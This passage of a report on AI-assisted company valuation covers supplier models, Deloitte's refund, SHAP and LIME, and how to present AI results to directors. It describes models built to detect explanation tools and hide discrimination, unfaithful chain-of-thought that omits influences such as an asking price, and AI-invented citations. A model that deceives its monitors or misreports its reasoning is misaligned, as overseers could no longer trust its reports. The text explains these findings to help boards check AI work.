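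RICS valuers must also take account of the international standards. Since January 31, 2025, the RICS valuation rules have referred to those standards and included a separate part on valuation models, according to isurv's *Red Book Global Standards incorporating IVS*. Most investment bankers are not RICS members, but a board can still ask its banker for the same written reliability decision. A banker who has checked the work should be able to produce one quickly.

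### Models from outside suppliers

A company that buys valuation software can't document what its supplier keeps secret. This problem was already common in finance in 2024. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of Britain's financial firms, surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46 percent reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, and 34 percent reported a complete one. The main reason for partial understanding was that firms understood models from outside suppliers less well than their own.

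The Bank of England published the next edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. Outside suppliers provided 39 percent of the AI systems that firms reported and 53 percent of those they considered most important, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In 2024, they accounted for a third of all uses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, and that most of the detailed findings come from 105 of the 196 participating firms. Dependence on suppliers has probably grown, but the figures don't show precisely how fast.

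A buyer who can't see inside a model can still test it, for example by benchmarking, which means comparing its results with known prices or with a simpler method. The pump maker could give the software ten companies that were sold after its training data ended and compare its valuations with the sale prices. It could also compare the software's valuation with one based on the median peer multiple. If the software gives a very different answer, the supplier should explain why.

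Sensitivity tests change one input at a time to see whether the result moves as it should. In the DCF example, raising growth from 3 to 4 percent should raise the value from $1,667 million to $2,000 million. Adding $10 million of debt, with the business and its cash unchanged, should reduce the owners' share by about $10 million. If a test fails, either the software has a fault or the user has misunderstood what the software measures. Passing shows only that the result changes sensibly when the inputs change.

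Bank supervisors have differed over whether testing a model from the outside is enough. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that American guidance from 2011, since replaced, allowed banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking for models bought from vendors. The United Arab Emirates' central bank prohibits banks from treating such a model as fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. If applied to valuation, the UAE rule would probably exclude most products built on a commercial language model.

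The contract can provide some of what testing cannot. Lewis Silkin says financial firms increasingly focus on terms such as audit rights, information about training data and limitations, control over model updates, and liability. A deal team should also ask for complete logs and for the supplier to keep the same model version available until the deal closes. A small buyer may lack the bargaining power to get all this. RICS firms must at least ask suppliers in writing about the training data's accuracy and known gaps, and about the extent of the supplier's liability. If the supplier doesn't answer, the firm records the missing information as a risk.

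European law gives some buyers another source of information. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, to supply documentation to companies that build products on those models. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers the model's release date, size, design, intended uses, training process, and the type and origin of its training data. Some entries, such as energy use, are only for the authorities.

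A valuation-software company can use the form to fill in part of its technical file. The form would not show how often the model uses an unsuitable discount rate, because the model's developer did not design or test the model for one buyer's valuations. The pump maker, as a customer of the software company, would usually have to ask the company to pass on the information in the form.

### The Deloitte Australia refund

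A client who buys a finished report has even less information with which to check it. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review by Deloitte Australia of a computer system that penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

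In October Deloitte agreed to refund the final installment of its fee, and the department published a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that the team had used a language model, GPT-4o. The department said the review's findings and recommendations had not changed, and Deloitte did not publicly confirm that AI had caused the errors.

Rudge pointed out that the corrected version replaced some invented references with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not rested on any particular source. A valuation can have the same defect. If an agent cites a nonexistent industry report for its 3 percent growth rate, finding a real report with the same figure corrects the citation but does not show that the rate was right. The analyst has to look at the evidence again and accept that it may support a different rate, such as 2 percent.

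Saving a copy of every source and noting which claims depend on it would have exposed the missing works before publication. Disclosing that a language model drafted part of the report would also have helped, because it would have given the client a reason to check the references.

### A sample record for directors

This record for the $1,667 million valuation uses the four runs above. The other details are invented.

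| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to bid for the target, and the highest price to offer |
| What the figure measures | The whole business on June 30, 2026, before subtracting debt and without any savings from the merger |
| Valuation | $1,667 million. A discount rate of 10% gives $1,429 million and 8% gives $2,000 million |
| Cash next year | $100 million, forecast by the target's managers. They fell short of their last three forecasts by an average of 8%. The same shortfall would give $1,533 million |
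| Discount rate | 9%, proposed by the agent and accepted by the finance chief. Two other runs used 9.5% and 10% |
| Long-term growth | 3% a year. The agent proposed 3.5%, which would give $1,818 million. An analyst lowered it to match the industry's growth over the past ten years |
| Use of AI | The agent read 140 files, proposed the assumptions and built the spreadsheet. It did not know the asking price |
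| Runs | Four, with results from $1,429 million to $1,867 million. The team discarded the highest because it treated a one-off payment as yearly cash |
| Checks | An analyst outside the deal team rebuilt the figure and traced each input to its source |
| Not checked | 22 contracts that only the agent read, and whether the largest customer will renew next year |
| Responsible | The finance chief, by name |
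| Further detail | Page references to the validation report and technical file |

A deal team will be most tempted to leave the "not checked" row blank. Filling it in lets the directors decide whether to wait for someone to read the contracts, lower the offer or accept the risk.

### When the file is complete and the valuation is wrong

Even if every entry in this record is accurate, the business could be worth much less than the valuation. If the largest customer leaves and yearly cash falls to $72 million, the same formula gives $1,200 million. A model that passes every test on past data can also fail when the market changes. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation, and recommends supplementing a model's output with other analysis.

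Documentation can make matters worse if directors take a thick file as proof of careful work. Teams that fill in the same form for every deal tend to copy their previous answers. If the list of limitations is the same for every target, probably nobody considered how the limitations apply to the current one.

Some errors can be found only with a record, though the objection is correct that a record cannot make an assumption true. In run 3, a reviewer could spot the insurance payment because the file showed what made up the $112 million. No paperwork would reveal a customer's private plan to leave, so someone has to call the customer, if the seller allows it.

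A record is also useful after the deal. If the business produces $85 million in its first year, the pump maker can see that the managers' forecast was wrong and that the agent accepted it. After several acquisitions, it could compare the agent's growth rates with actual growth and adjust the next valuation if the agent's rates had usually been too high.

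## What can interpretability tools tell a director?

Interpretability tools can help a director understand why a machine-learning model valued a particular company at, say, 13 times its yearly earnings. They show what drove the model's output, or how the output would change if the inputs changed. A complete technical file may not explain this, even if it shows how accurately the model valued past companies. Some models are simple enough to understand without these tools.

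### Models simple enough to read

Suppose a model uses only two facts about a company, whether its revenue is growing fast and whether its profit margin is high, to predict the multiple of yearly earnings that a buyer would pay:

| | Ordinary margin | High margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 8 | 9 |
| High growth | 10 | 13 |

This is a decision tree with only two questions. A director can follow any company through it and see what it leaves out. If the target has just lost its largest customer, she knows the tree does not account for the loss, because neither question is about customers.

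An additive model works out a separate effect for each input and adds the effects together:

multiple = 8 + effect of growth + effect of margin + …

Each effect can be a curve, so growth might add little up to 5 percent a year and much more above that. The director can look at one curve at a time. But in the table, high growth alone adds 2 and high margin alone adds 1. Adding those effects gives 11 for a company with both, rather than the table's 13. Newer additive models, such as the explainable boosting machine (EBM), can capture the missing 2 by adding an effect for a pair of inputs.

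*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for using readable models when a mistake would be serious, instead of using a second model to explain a black box. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or whose owner keeps it secret. Rudin points out that a perfectly accurate explanation would make the black box unnecessary, so every explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matches the black box 90 percent of the time, users don't know which 10 percent to distrust.

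Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1 percent of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. Rudin reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS does. She adds that there is no obvious way to make money from such a simple model, which may be one reason suppliers offer boards so few of them.

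### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that complicated models predict better on data that comes in tables with meaningful columns, as company accounts do. When she helped predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on the same data. The team gained much more by using the results to find and fix faults in the data.

Later test results are mixed. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that EBMs ranked above XGBoost, a popular black-box method, on a collection of datasets where the task was to predict a number. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and also found EBMs among the best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at predicting categories, such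 as whether a company will receive a bid. The two studies used the same public collection of data, so they are not independent evidence. Billa and colleagues also excluded datasets with many missing values, whereas most private companies' financial figures are missing from commercial databases.

Other results favor complicated models. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs in combination. In a ranking of 37 methods on 51 datasets in *Thinking in Depth* (2026), the top 18 were all neural networks, boosted trees (which add up many decision trees) or large pretrained models. But a method can win a ranking by a small margin, so the ranking does not show how much accuracy a board would give up by choosing a simpler model.

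*What Makes a Peer?*, the study of private-company valuation, has evidence closer to a deal. Its boosted trees explained 46 percent of the variation in valuations (on a logarithmic scale) among companies held out of training, while an ordinary linear regression explained 36 percent. The study did not report results for an additive model with curves, which might have closed part of the gap.

A model can also be readable only in theory. Koike (2026) observes in *BAM* that EBMs and similar models often learn effects for pairs of inputs that are too jagged for an expert to check against her knowledge of the subject. Koike's model restricts each pair's effect to a simple hill shape, and was about as accurate as standard additive models on six datasets.

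A board can ask the deal team to run a readable model on the same data as the black box. If the readable model has a median error of 22 percent and the black box 20 percent, the difference is about $33 million on a valuation of $1,667 million. That is small compared with the median gap of 25 percent between human analysts, and a board might accept it so that it can see what the model leaves out. If the errors are 35 and 20 percent, the black box is probably the better choice, and the directors will need tools to examine it.

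### Shapley values

The valuation model in *What Makes a Peer?* has 1,859 decision trees, far too many to read. The researchers explained it with SHAP, a tool based on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. In a valuation, SHAP divides the difference between the company's predicted multiple and a starting point among the model's inputs.

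The formula measures how much the prediction changes when an input joins each possible group of the other inputs. With n for the number of inputs, S for a group that does not include input i, and v for the model's prediction, the version in *Prompt Valuation Based on Shapley Values* (2023) amounts to:

credit for i = (1/n) × sum over every S of [v(S and i) − v(S)] / (number of possible groups the size of S)

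The two-input model is small enough to work out by hand. It starts from 8 times earnings and gives 13 times earnings for a company with high growth and a high margin.

- Growth adds 2 if it joins first (from 8 to 10) and 4 if it joins after margin (from 9 to 13). Its credit is the average, 3.
- Margin adds 1 if it joins first (from 8 to 9) and 3 if it joins after growth (from 10 to 13). Its credit is 2.

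The credits of 3 and 2 add up to the whole difference between the base multiple of 8 and the final multiple of 13. If the company earns $20 million a year, a chart in the board paper could show a base of $160 million, $60 million for growth and $40 million for margin, totaling $260 million.

If the company's growth slowed, the model would cut the valuation by $80 million, because the multiple would fall from 13 to 9. A director might reasonably conclude from this chart that the loss would be $60 million. The chart shows the smaller figure because growth and margin together add 2 more to the multiple than they do separately, and SHAP splits that extra 2 between them, although losing either one would remove all of it.

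The credits also explain only the model's arithmetic, not what makes a company valuable. Suppose buyers pay extra for patents, and companies with patents tend to have high margins. A model without patent data will credit the premium to the margin. If the pump maker's managers raised the target's margin by cutting maintenance, the model would predict a higher multiple, but a sensible buyer would not pay it.

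*What Makes a Peer?* reports that the type of deal, such as an early funding round, made the largest average contribution to its model's predictions, at 1.31. Country contributed 1.17 and revenue only 0.22. Because the model works in logarithms, these figures mean that the deal type typically raised or lowered a valuation by a factor of about 3.7, and revenue by a factor of about 1.25. The low figure for revenue doesn't show that revenue hardly affects what a private company is worth, because the database had no revenue figure for 78 percent of the companies and the model probably had to infer their size from other facts.

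To leave an input out, common versions of SHAP also substitute values from other companies. This can create companies that could not exist, such as a software firm with a steelmaker's factories, and the credits then depend partly on how the model values those companies. Checking every group of inputs is often impractical. The 27 inputs in *What Makes a Peer?* form about 134 million groups, so software relies on samples or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

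### LIME, counterfactuals and plots

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, answers the question: "Which inputs matter most to the model for companies very similar to this one?" It makes many slightly altered copies of the company, runs the black box on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe the method as choosing the simple formula g with the lowest total of:

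sum over the copies of closeness × (black box's prediction − g's prediction)² + complexity of g

The closeness term gives more weight to copies that resemble the company, and the complexity term favors formulas with few inputs. In the resulting formula, each extra percentage point of growth might add 0.3 to the multiple.

LIME and SHAP can give different answers even when both work correctly. Suppose the two-input model counts growth above 10 percent as high, and the target is growing at 25 percent. If LIME's copies all have growth between 22 and 28 percent, the differences in growth don't change the prediction, so LIME gives growth no weight, while SHAP gives it a credit of 3.

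A counterfactual answers the question: "What would have to be different for the answer to change?" Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe it as the smallest change in the inputs that would change the output, and suggest that laypeople may find it easier to use than a technical explanation. For a board, the most useful change is the one that would bring the value down to the price. If the pump maker offers $1,600 million for the business valued at $1,667 million, any one of these changes would remove the surplus:

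- cash next year of $96 million instead of $100 million
- long-term growth of 2.75 percent instead of 3 percent
- a discount rate of 9.25 percent instead of 9 percent

In the sample board record, the target's managers fell short of their forecasts by an average of 8 percent, and a shortfall half that size would be enough to change the result. The board should see several counterfactuals, because there is no obvious way to tell whether a change of $4 million is smaller than a change of a quarter of a percentage point.

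A partial dependence plot shows how the model's output changes, on average, as one input changes. To plot growth, the software sets it to the same level for every company in the data, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other levels. In the two-input model, if half the companies have high margins, the average multiple rises by 3, from 8.5 to 11.5, when growth goes from ordinary to high. No single company would see that increase, because the multiple rises by 2 for companies with ordinary margins and by 4 for those with high margins. Software can also draw a separate line for each company, which would show the difference.

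### Why an explanation can be wrong

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limits of interpretability tools. Their explanations can misrepresent the model, change drastically after a small change in the data, or fail to hold for a wider population. There is no agreed way to check whether an explanation is correct, and a misleading one can look plausible.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) measured the first problem by trying to rebuild models' predictions from explanations alone. The study turned each explanation into one curve per input, added the curves and compared the result with the model's predictions on new data. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than always giving the model's average prediction. Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, SHAP scored 0.80, partial dependence plots 0.70 and LIME 0.54.

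Even the best of these tools missed about a fifth of the variation in the models' output. Part of that gap comes from combinations of inputs, which a separate curve for each input cannot show. None of the datasets concerned companies. The test also scores a tool's summary of the whole model, so an explanation of one company's valuation could be more or less accurate.

A validator can test for instability by making a trivial change to the inputs and running the tool again. If correcting the target's revenue from $50.0 million to $50.4 million leaves the valuation almost unchanged but moves growth from first to fifth in the explanation's ranking of factors, the board paper should not mention the ranking. It is harder to check whether an explanation generalizes. A chart that describes how a model values large listed companies may be wrong for a family-owned one, and the deal team may have few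 family-owned companies to test it on.

Researchers who study these tools also lack a correct answer to compare explanations with, so they score them with indirect measures, such as how simple they are. Selbæk and Hammer damaged some explanations to test whether six of these measures would detect it. The damaged versions scored better than the originals on measures that reward simplicity. A supplier's claim that its explanations score well may therefore mean little unless the supplier says what the score measures.

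### Tools that disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 of 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies said they had often seen tools disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then applied six tools, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to several models. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, the two tools in 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders.

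The tools tended to disagree more on models that were more complex or had more inputs. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on an image-recognition model, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The other four tools work differently, using the model's internal mathematics, so a deal team that uses only LIME and SHAP might see fewer conflicts.

Krishna and colleagues also asked people who work with such models how they resolve disagreements between tools. In 86 percent of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting their favorite tool, or did not know what to do. A deal team in that position can easily end up with the chart that best supports the deal. The team should choose its tools before it sees any results, and tell the board if the tools disagreed.

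### Models built to deceive the tools

Slack and colleagues showed that the builder of a model can deliberately fool LIME and SHAP. They built models that made predictions about people using only race or, for a set of German loan applicants, only gender. They then added a program that recognized the artificial cases the tools create. The model switched to a harmless rule for those cases but kept discriminating when it made predictions about real people.

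One harmless input, used as a decoy, kept LIME from ranking race or gender as the most important input in 91 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, and kept SHAP from doing so in 84 to 100 percent. Two decoys worked less often against SHAP, in 67 and 71 percent of cases on the two datasets tested. The models disguised against SHAP also had a drawback, because they matched the original predictions for only 75 to 91 percent of real people.

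In a takeover, a dishonest supplier could use the same trick to hide that its software mostly repeats the seller's asking price. Slack and colleagues demonstrated the trick in a laboratory, which doesn't show that anyone has used it in a deal. Later work, such as *SHLIME* (2025), looks for explanations that resist it. A buyer can test the software on real companies that the supplier has not seen, because the trick only works if the software can distinguish real cases from artificial ones.

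### What a language model writes about its reasoning

These tools work best when a model has a fixed list of inputs. An agent that reads 140 files has no such list. The tools can treat each word as an input instead. But when Krishna and colleagues tried this on a model that sorted news articles, most pairs of tools gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the words they ranked most important.

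Directors are more likely to see the agent's own account, such as a paragraph that gives reasons for a growth rate of 3.5 percent. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers usually have to look for inconsistencies because they cannot easily observe that process. For example, they can ask two questions that cannot both be answered "yes" and check whether the model gives plausible reasons for saying yes to both.

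Another test is to alter a model's written reasoning and check whether its final answer changes. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers have done this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording it. If a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the written steps probably did not determine it.

A third test adds a hint to the question and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Newer models have replaced both, but the test closely resembles a deal in which someone mentions the asking price to an AI agent. The agent's valuation might move toward that price while its written reasons refer only to growth and risk.

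Models that reason at length seem to be more faithful than those that don't. *Lie to Me* cites a study that found three such models substantially more faithful, though it used only one kind of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* also found an improvement, but concluded that such models were "still not entirely faithful". Another study cited in *Lie to Me* found that models can appear faithful while leaving out important factors.

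A model's private reasoning may also reveal more than its answer. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that reasoning drafts can be more faithful than the text users see, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines gaps between reasoning and answers in models that anyone can download. There was such a gap in Merchant and Levy's Activision example. A deal team should therefore save the reasoning as well as the answer, although some suppliers show users only a summary of the reasoning.

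### Research on models' internals

Researchers have begun to trace how a model calculates its answers. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another calculated the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its explanation was the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is correct but isn't the method it had used.

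The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were far simpler than valuing a company from a data room. Other researchers use small programs called probes to read specific information from a model's internal activity, such as whether an answer it is working on is likely to be correct.

Interpretability tools cannot yet give a board an explanation of a DCF. Most leading models are closed to outside researchers, so an adviser using one cannot examine its internals. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that even when a developer publishes a model's internal numbers, it is still hard to assess how the model will behave in future.

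### Checks that do not need the model's account

A board can learn more from checks that work whether or not the agent has described its reasoning accurately. If the agent cites an industry report for its 3.5 percent growth rate, an analyst can open the report to see whether the figure is there, whether it covers industrial pumps, and whether it is a forecast or a past average. The board then knows how well the report supports the rate, even if the agent chose it for some other reason.

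Recalculation tests whether the price follows from the assumptions. If an analyst puts the agent's stated assumptions into the DCF formula and gets a different figure, she has found either a mistake in the agent's work or an undisclosed assumption.

The team can test whether the asking price influenced the agent by running it with and without that price. If the average valuation is $1,640 million over 20 runs without the price and $1,850 million over 20 runs with it, the price has very probably affected the result, even if the agent never mentions it. The team needs this many runs because the four in the documentation example differed by as much as $438 million on the same request, so a gap of $210 million between two single runs would be weak evidence.

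The team can also remove a document from the data room, such as a letter in which the largest customer gives notice. Removing that letter should raise the valuation. If the average valuation doesn't change, the agent probably overlooked the letter or gave it no weight. The test cannot show what the right valuation is, so someone then has to decide how much the lost customer matters.

### What a director can conclude

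| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A readable model | Which facts the model counts, and how | That the facts it leaves out are unimportant |
| SHAP | Which inputs moved this prediction away from the starting point | What causes value, or how much value a change would remove |
| LIME | Which inputs matter to the model for very similar companies | That an input with no weight never matters |
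| Counterfactual | How small a change would bring the value down to the price | How likely that change is |
| Partial dependence plot | How the model's output changes with one input on average | How much it would change for this company |
| A language model's written reasoning | Which assumptions and sources to check | Why the model chose them |
| A traced source | That the figure exists and covers the right subject | That the figure suits this target |
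| Recalculation | That the price follows from the stated assumptions | That the assumptions are reasonable |
| Repeated runs with one input changed | Whether that input affects the valuation | Whether it should |

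## How should AI results be put before directors?

An explanation of an AI valuation is useful to a board if it helps directors notice when the valuation is wrong. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people notice such errors, but mostly with people recruited online and seldom with directors.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in the United States estimated apartment prices in New York City. In the first, some people used a model based on two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used a model based on eight. Half of them could see the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, and half saw only its prediction. Another group had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same predictions, so any difference between their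 estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

The model helped people with ordinary apartments, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

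In the third experiment, people priced every apartment before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some people also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The researchers suspect the formula's numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. A chart of what drove a valuation could likewise distract directors from the loss of a customer.

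### Explanations of wrong answers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had 1,626 online workers judge product reviews or answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. For beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent. Also highlighting the words behind the answer did not improve accuracy, which was 88 percent, because explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations helped people reject wrong answers, perhaps because the AI's mistakes were easy to spot.

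Explanations written by language models are more persuasive than highlighted words. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. When an answer was wrong, 78 percent of people agreed with it if it came without an explanation, and 83 percent if it came with one. Explanations also reduced the share likely to ask a follow-up question from 65 to 28 percent. This second effect may matter more in a boardroom, because directors check results mainly by asking questions.

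A newer study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), found that explanations can help. When 27 people solved visual puzzles, seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37 to 50 percent, and an explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate. On law-school questions, however, explanations by ChatGPT-5 raised accuracy from 49 to 73 percent, well above the AI's own 60 percent. People corrected 48 percent of the AI's mistakes with these explanations, compared with 28 percent without them. Each group had only 20 people.

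One likely reason for the difference is that a reader can check a logical argument from the page alone. She can check the arithmetic of a DCF the same way, but she cannot tell from even a well-written paragraph whether demand for pumps will grow by 3 percent a year.

### How far directors resemble the participants

Researchers measure anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has just seen, with the weight of advice:

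weight of advice = |second estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

A director who thinks a business is worth $1,400 million, sees the agent's figure of $1,667 million and settles on about $1,533 million has given the agent's figure a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found an average weight of 0.51, and people gave the advice more weight under time pressure. Moving halfway to the AI's figure is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the person, but it is a mistake if the agent has counted a one-off insurance payment as cash the business receives every year.

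The participants most like directors were the nearly 300 managers and executives in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025). They forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead, then revised it after consulting either ChatGPT or each other. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and their forecasts improved. But everyone forecast the same share over the same month, and the more optimistic forecasts would have looked better if the price had risen further.

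Directors know more about business than the online workers in the experiments, decide together and can question the analyst. They also have less time for each number and risk more personally by opposing a chief executive in front of colleagues. The Trans Union directors were experienced, but they did not ask how Van Gorkom had chosen $55. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which mistakes to guard against than of how often directors make them.

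### Which practices have evidence behind them

The best-tested practice is to tell directors what is unusual about the target. The warning in the fourth apartment experiment worked because it pointed people to a specific fact that the model handled badly. A general statement that AI can make mistakes would not do that. For the pump maker, the warning might be that one customer accounts for 30 percent of the target's sales.

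Some evidence supports showing directors only the few assumptions that affect the answer most. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw all eight parts of the formula made the worst estimates of any group given a model. Three assumptions determine the $1,667 million figure, so a board paper has little reason to list 20.

The evidence for making an independent estimate before seeing the AI's figure is weaker than it looks. The third apartment experiment also made other changes, such as no longer asking people to guess the model's prediction. In the Nvidia study, executives made private forecasts before they opened ChatGPT and still did worse afterward, according to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025). A first estimate at least gives the board something to compare with the AI's figure. An analyst or outside valuer should make and date it.

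The practice of showing directors where valuation methods disagree rests mostly on custom. Bankers have long presented several valuations side by side, and a study by Kim and colleagues indirectly supports doing so. People agreed with 83 percent of a model's wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, but with 70 percent when it contradicted itself. A board paper that leaves out a disagreement between two methods removes a similar clue that an answer may be wrong. However, only three of the model's answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them.

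Deal teams also customarily give directors a range before a single figure. This may reduce anchoring on one figure, but the range has to reflect the actual uncertainty. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' forecasts of share returns were too optimistic and that the ranges they gave were too narrow. A deal team should therefore build the range from past errors and tested assumptions rather than by asking the agent how sure it is.

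Showing people a model's error record can have mixed effects. Cohen and colleagues told people solving the visual puzzles that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time, but these people were right only 50 percent of the time and would have done better to follow the AI more often. A record is more useful if it shows which kinds of company the model gets wrong.

The last practice is to state plainly what AI did and who checked it. Labeling a figure as AI-generated may not make directors more careful. In the third apartment experiment, people followed advice labeled "Human Expert" about as closely as the same advice labeled "Model". The statement is useful mainly because directors can see from it whom to question. Providing sources also helps. In the study by Kim and colleagues, when answers came without an explanation, adding source links cut agreement with wrong answers from 78 to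 68 percent, although 189 of the 308 people never opened a link.

### A sample board page

Suppose the pump maker's managers want permission to pay up to $1,600 million. The table compares two versions of the page they could give the board. Details not taken from the earlier examples are invented.

| | Poor page | Better page |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $1,667 million | $1,314 million to $2,000 million, with a central estimate of $1,667 million |
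| Against the price | $67 million more than we would pay | The surplus disappears if cash next year is $96 million instead of $100 million. The target's managers fall 8% short on average, which would mean $92 million |
| Assumptions | A chart ranking 20 factors by importance | Cash of $100 million next year, a discount rate of 9% and growth of 3% |
| Unusual features | None listed | One customer provides 30% of sales. Losing it could reduce the value to $1,200 million |
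| Other estimates | "Several methods support this value" | $1,538 million from an analyst who had not seen the agent's figure, $1,500 million from comparable companies and $1,750 million from past transactions |
| Error record | "Proven accuracy" | For eight companies sold after the agent's training data ended, its median error was 18%. Six valuations were too high |
| Use of AI | "AI-powered analysis of 140 files" | The agent read the files, proposed the assumptions and built the spreadsheet. An analyst cut growth from 3.5% to 3% |
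| Checks | "Reviewed by the deal team" | An analyst outside the team traced every input. Nobody has read 22 of the contracts |
| Decision | Approve the purchase | Bid up to $1,600 million, set a lower limit, or wait until someone has read the contracts and called the customer |

The low end of the range, 92/(0.10 − 0.03), assumes the managers' usual shortfall and a discount rate of 10 percent. The high end uses the unadjusted forecast and a discount rate of 8 percent.

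The figures on the poor page are all correct, but a director reading it would think the deal was a modest bargain. The better page shows that two of the three other estimates are below the price. The directors could still reasonably approve the bid, perhaps because merger savings would be worth more than the gap, but they would know they were relying on those savings.

The better page is also harder to read, so a board with ten other items on its agenda may prefer the short version. A chair who wants a discussion has to allow time for it.

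### Who chooses what directors see

Managers who have worked on a deal for months usually want it to happen, and running a larger company may bring them higher pay. An adviser might earn $1 million for its opinion and another $14 million only if the deal closes. Both can make the price look better without falsifying anything.

The choice of range is one example. Moving the discount rate one point either way gives a range of $1,429 million to $2,000 million. The midpoint is $1,714 million, $48 million above the central estimate, because a lower rate adds more value than a higher rate removes. The range can therefore look balanced even though it is skewed upward. A deal team can also ask a language model to draft the board paper as a case for approval.

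A board can limit this by agreeing on the layout of the page before anyone proposes a deal, so that an empty row is easy to notice. It can have someone outside the deal team, such as the head of internal audit, fill in the rows on checks and other estimates. It can also pay a second adviser a fixed fee whether or not the deal closes. Even then, the second adviser is not fully independent if it hopes for more work from the same managers.

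### AI summaries of board papers

Directors may read an AI summary instead of the page the deal team wrote. In the Diligent survey, about 30 percent of directors had used generative AI to summarize board materials, and overall use for board work rose from 66 percent in September 2025 to 82 percent in June 2026. Nolen (2026), in *Board AI use rises*, adds that 54 percent of these directors had no guidance on using it. Cooper and Morrison (2026), in *How boards are using AI today*, report that nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled or standardized AI for board activities.

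Other surveys give different figures, partly because they count different people. NHH found that 40 percent of Norwegian board members who used AI, or about 29 percent of all respondents, had it pre-read or summarize papers. OnBoard, which sells board software as Diligent does, put directors' AI use at 92 percent in its *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026). According to OnBoard's *Why Directors Running the Most AI Tools Have the Biggest Problem*, 54 percent of those users, or about half of all directors surveyed, used AI to summarize board papers.

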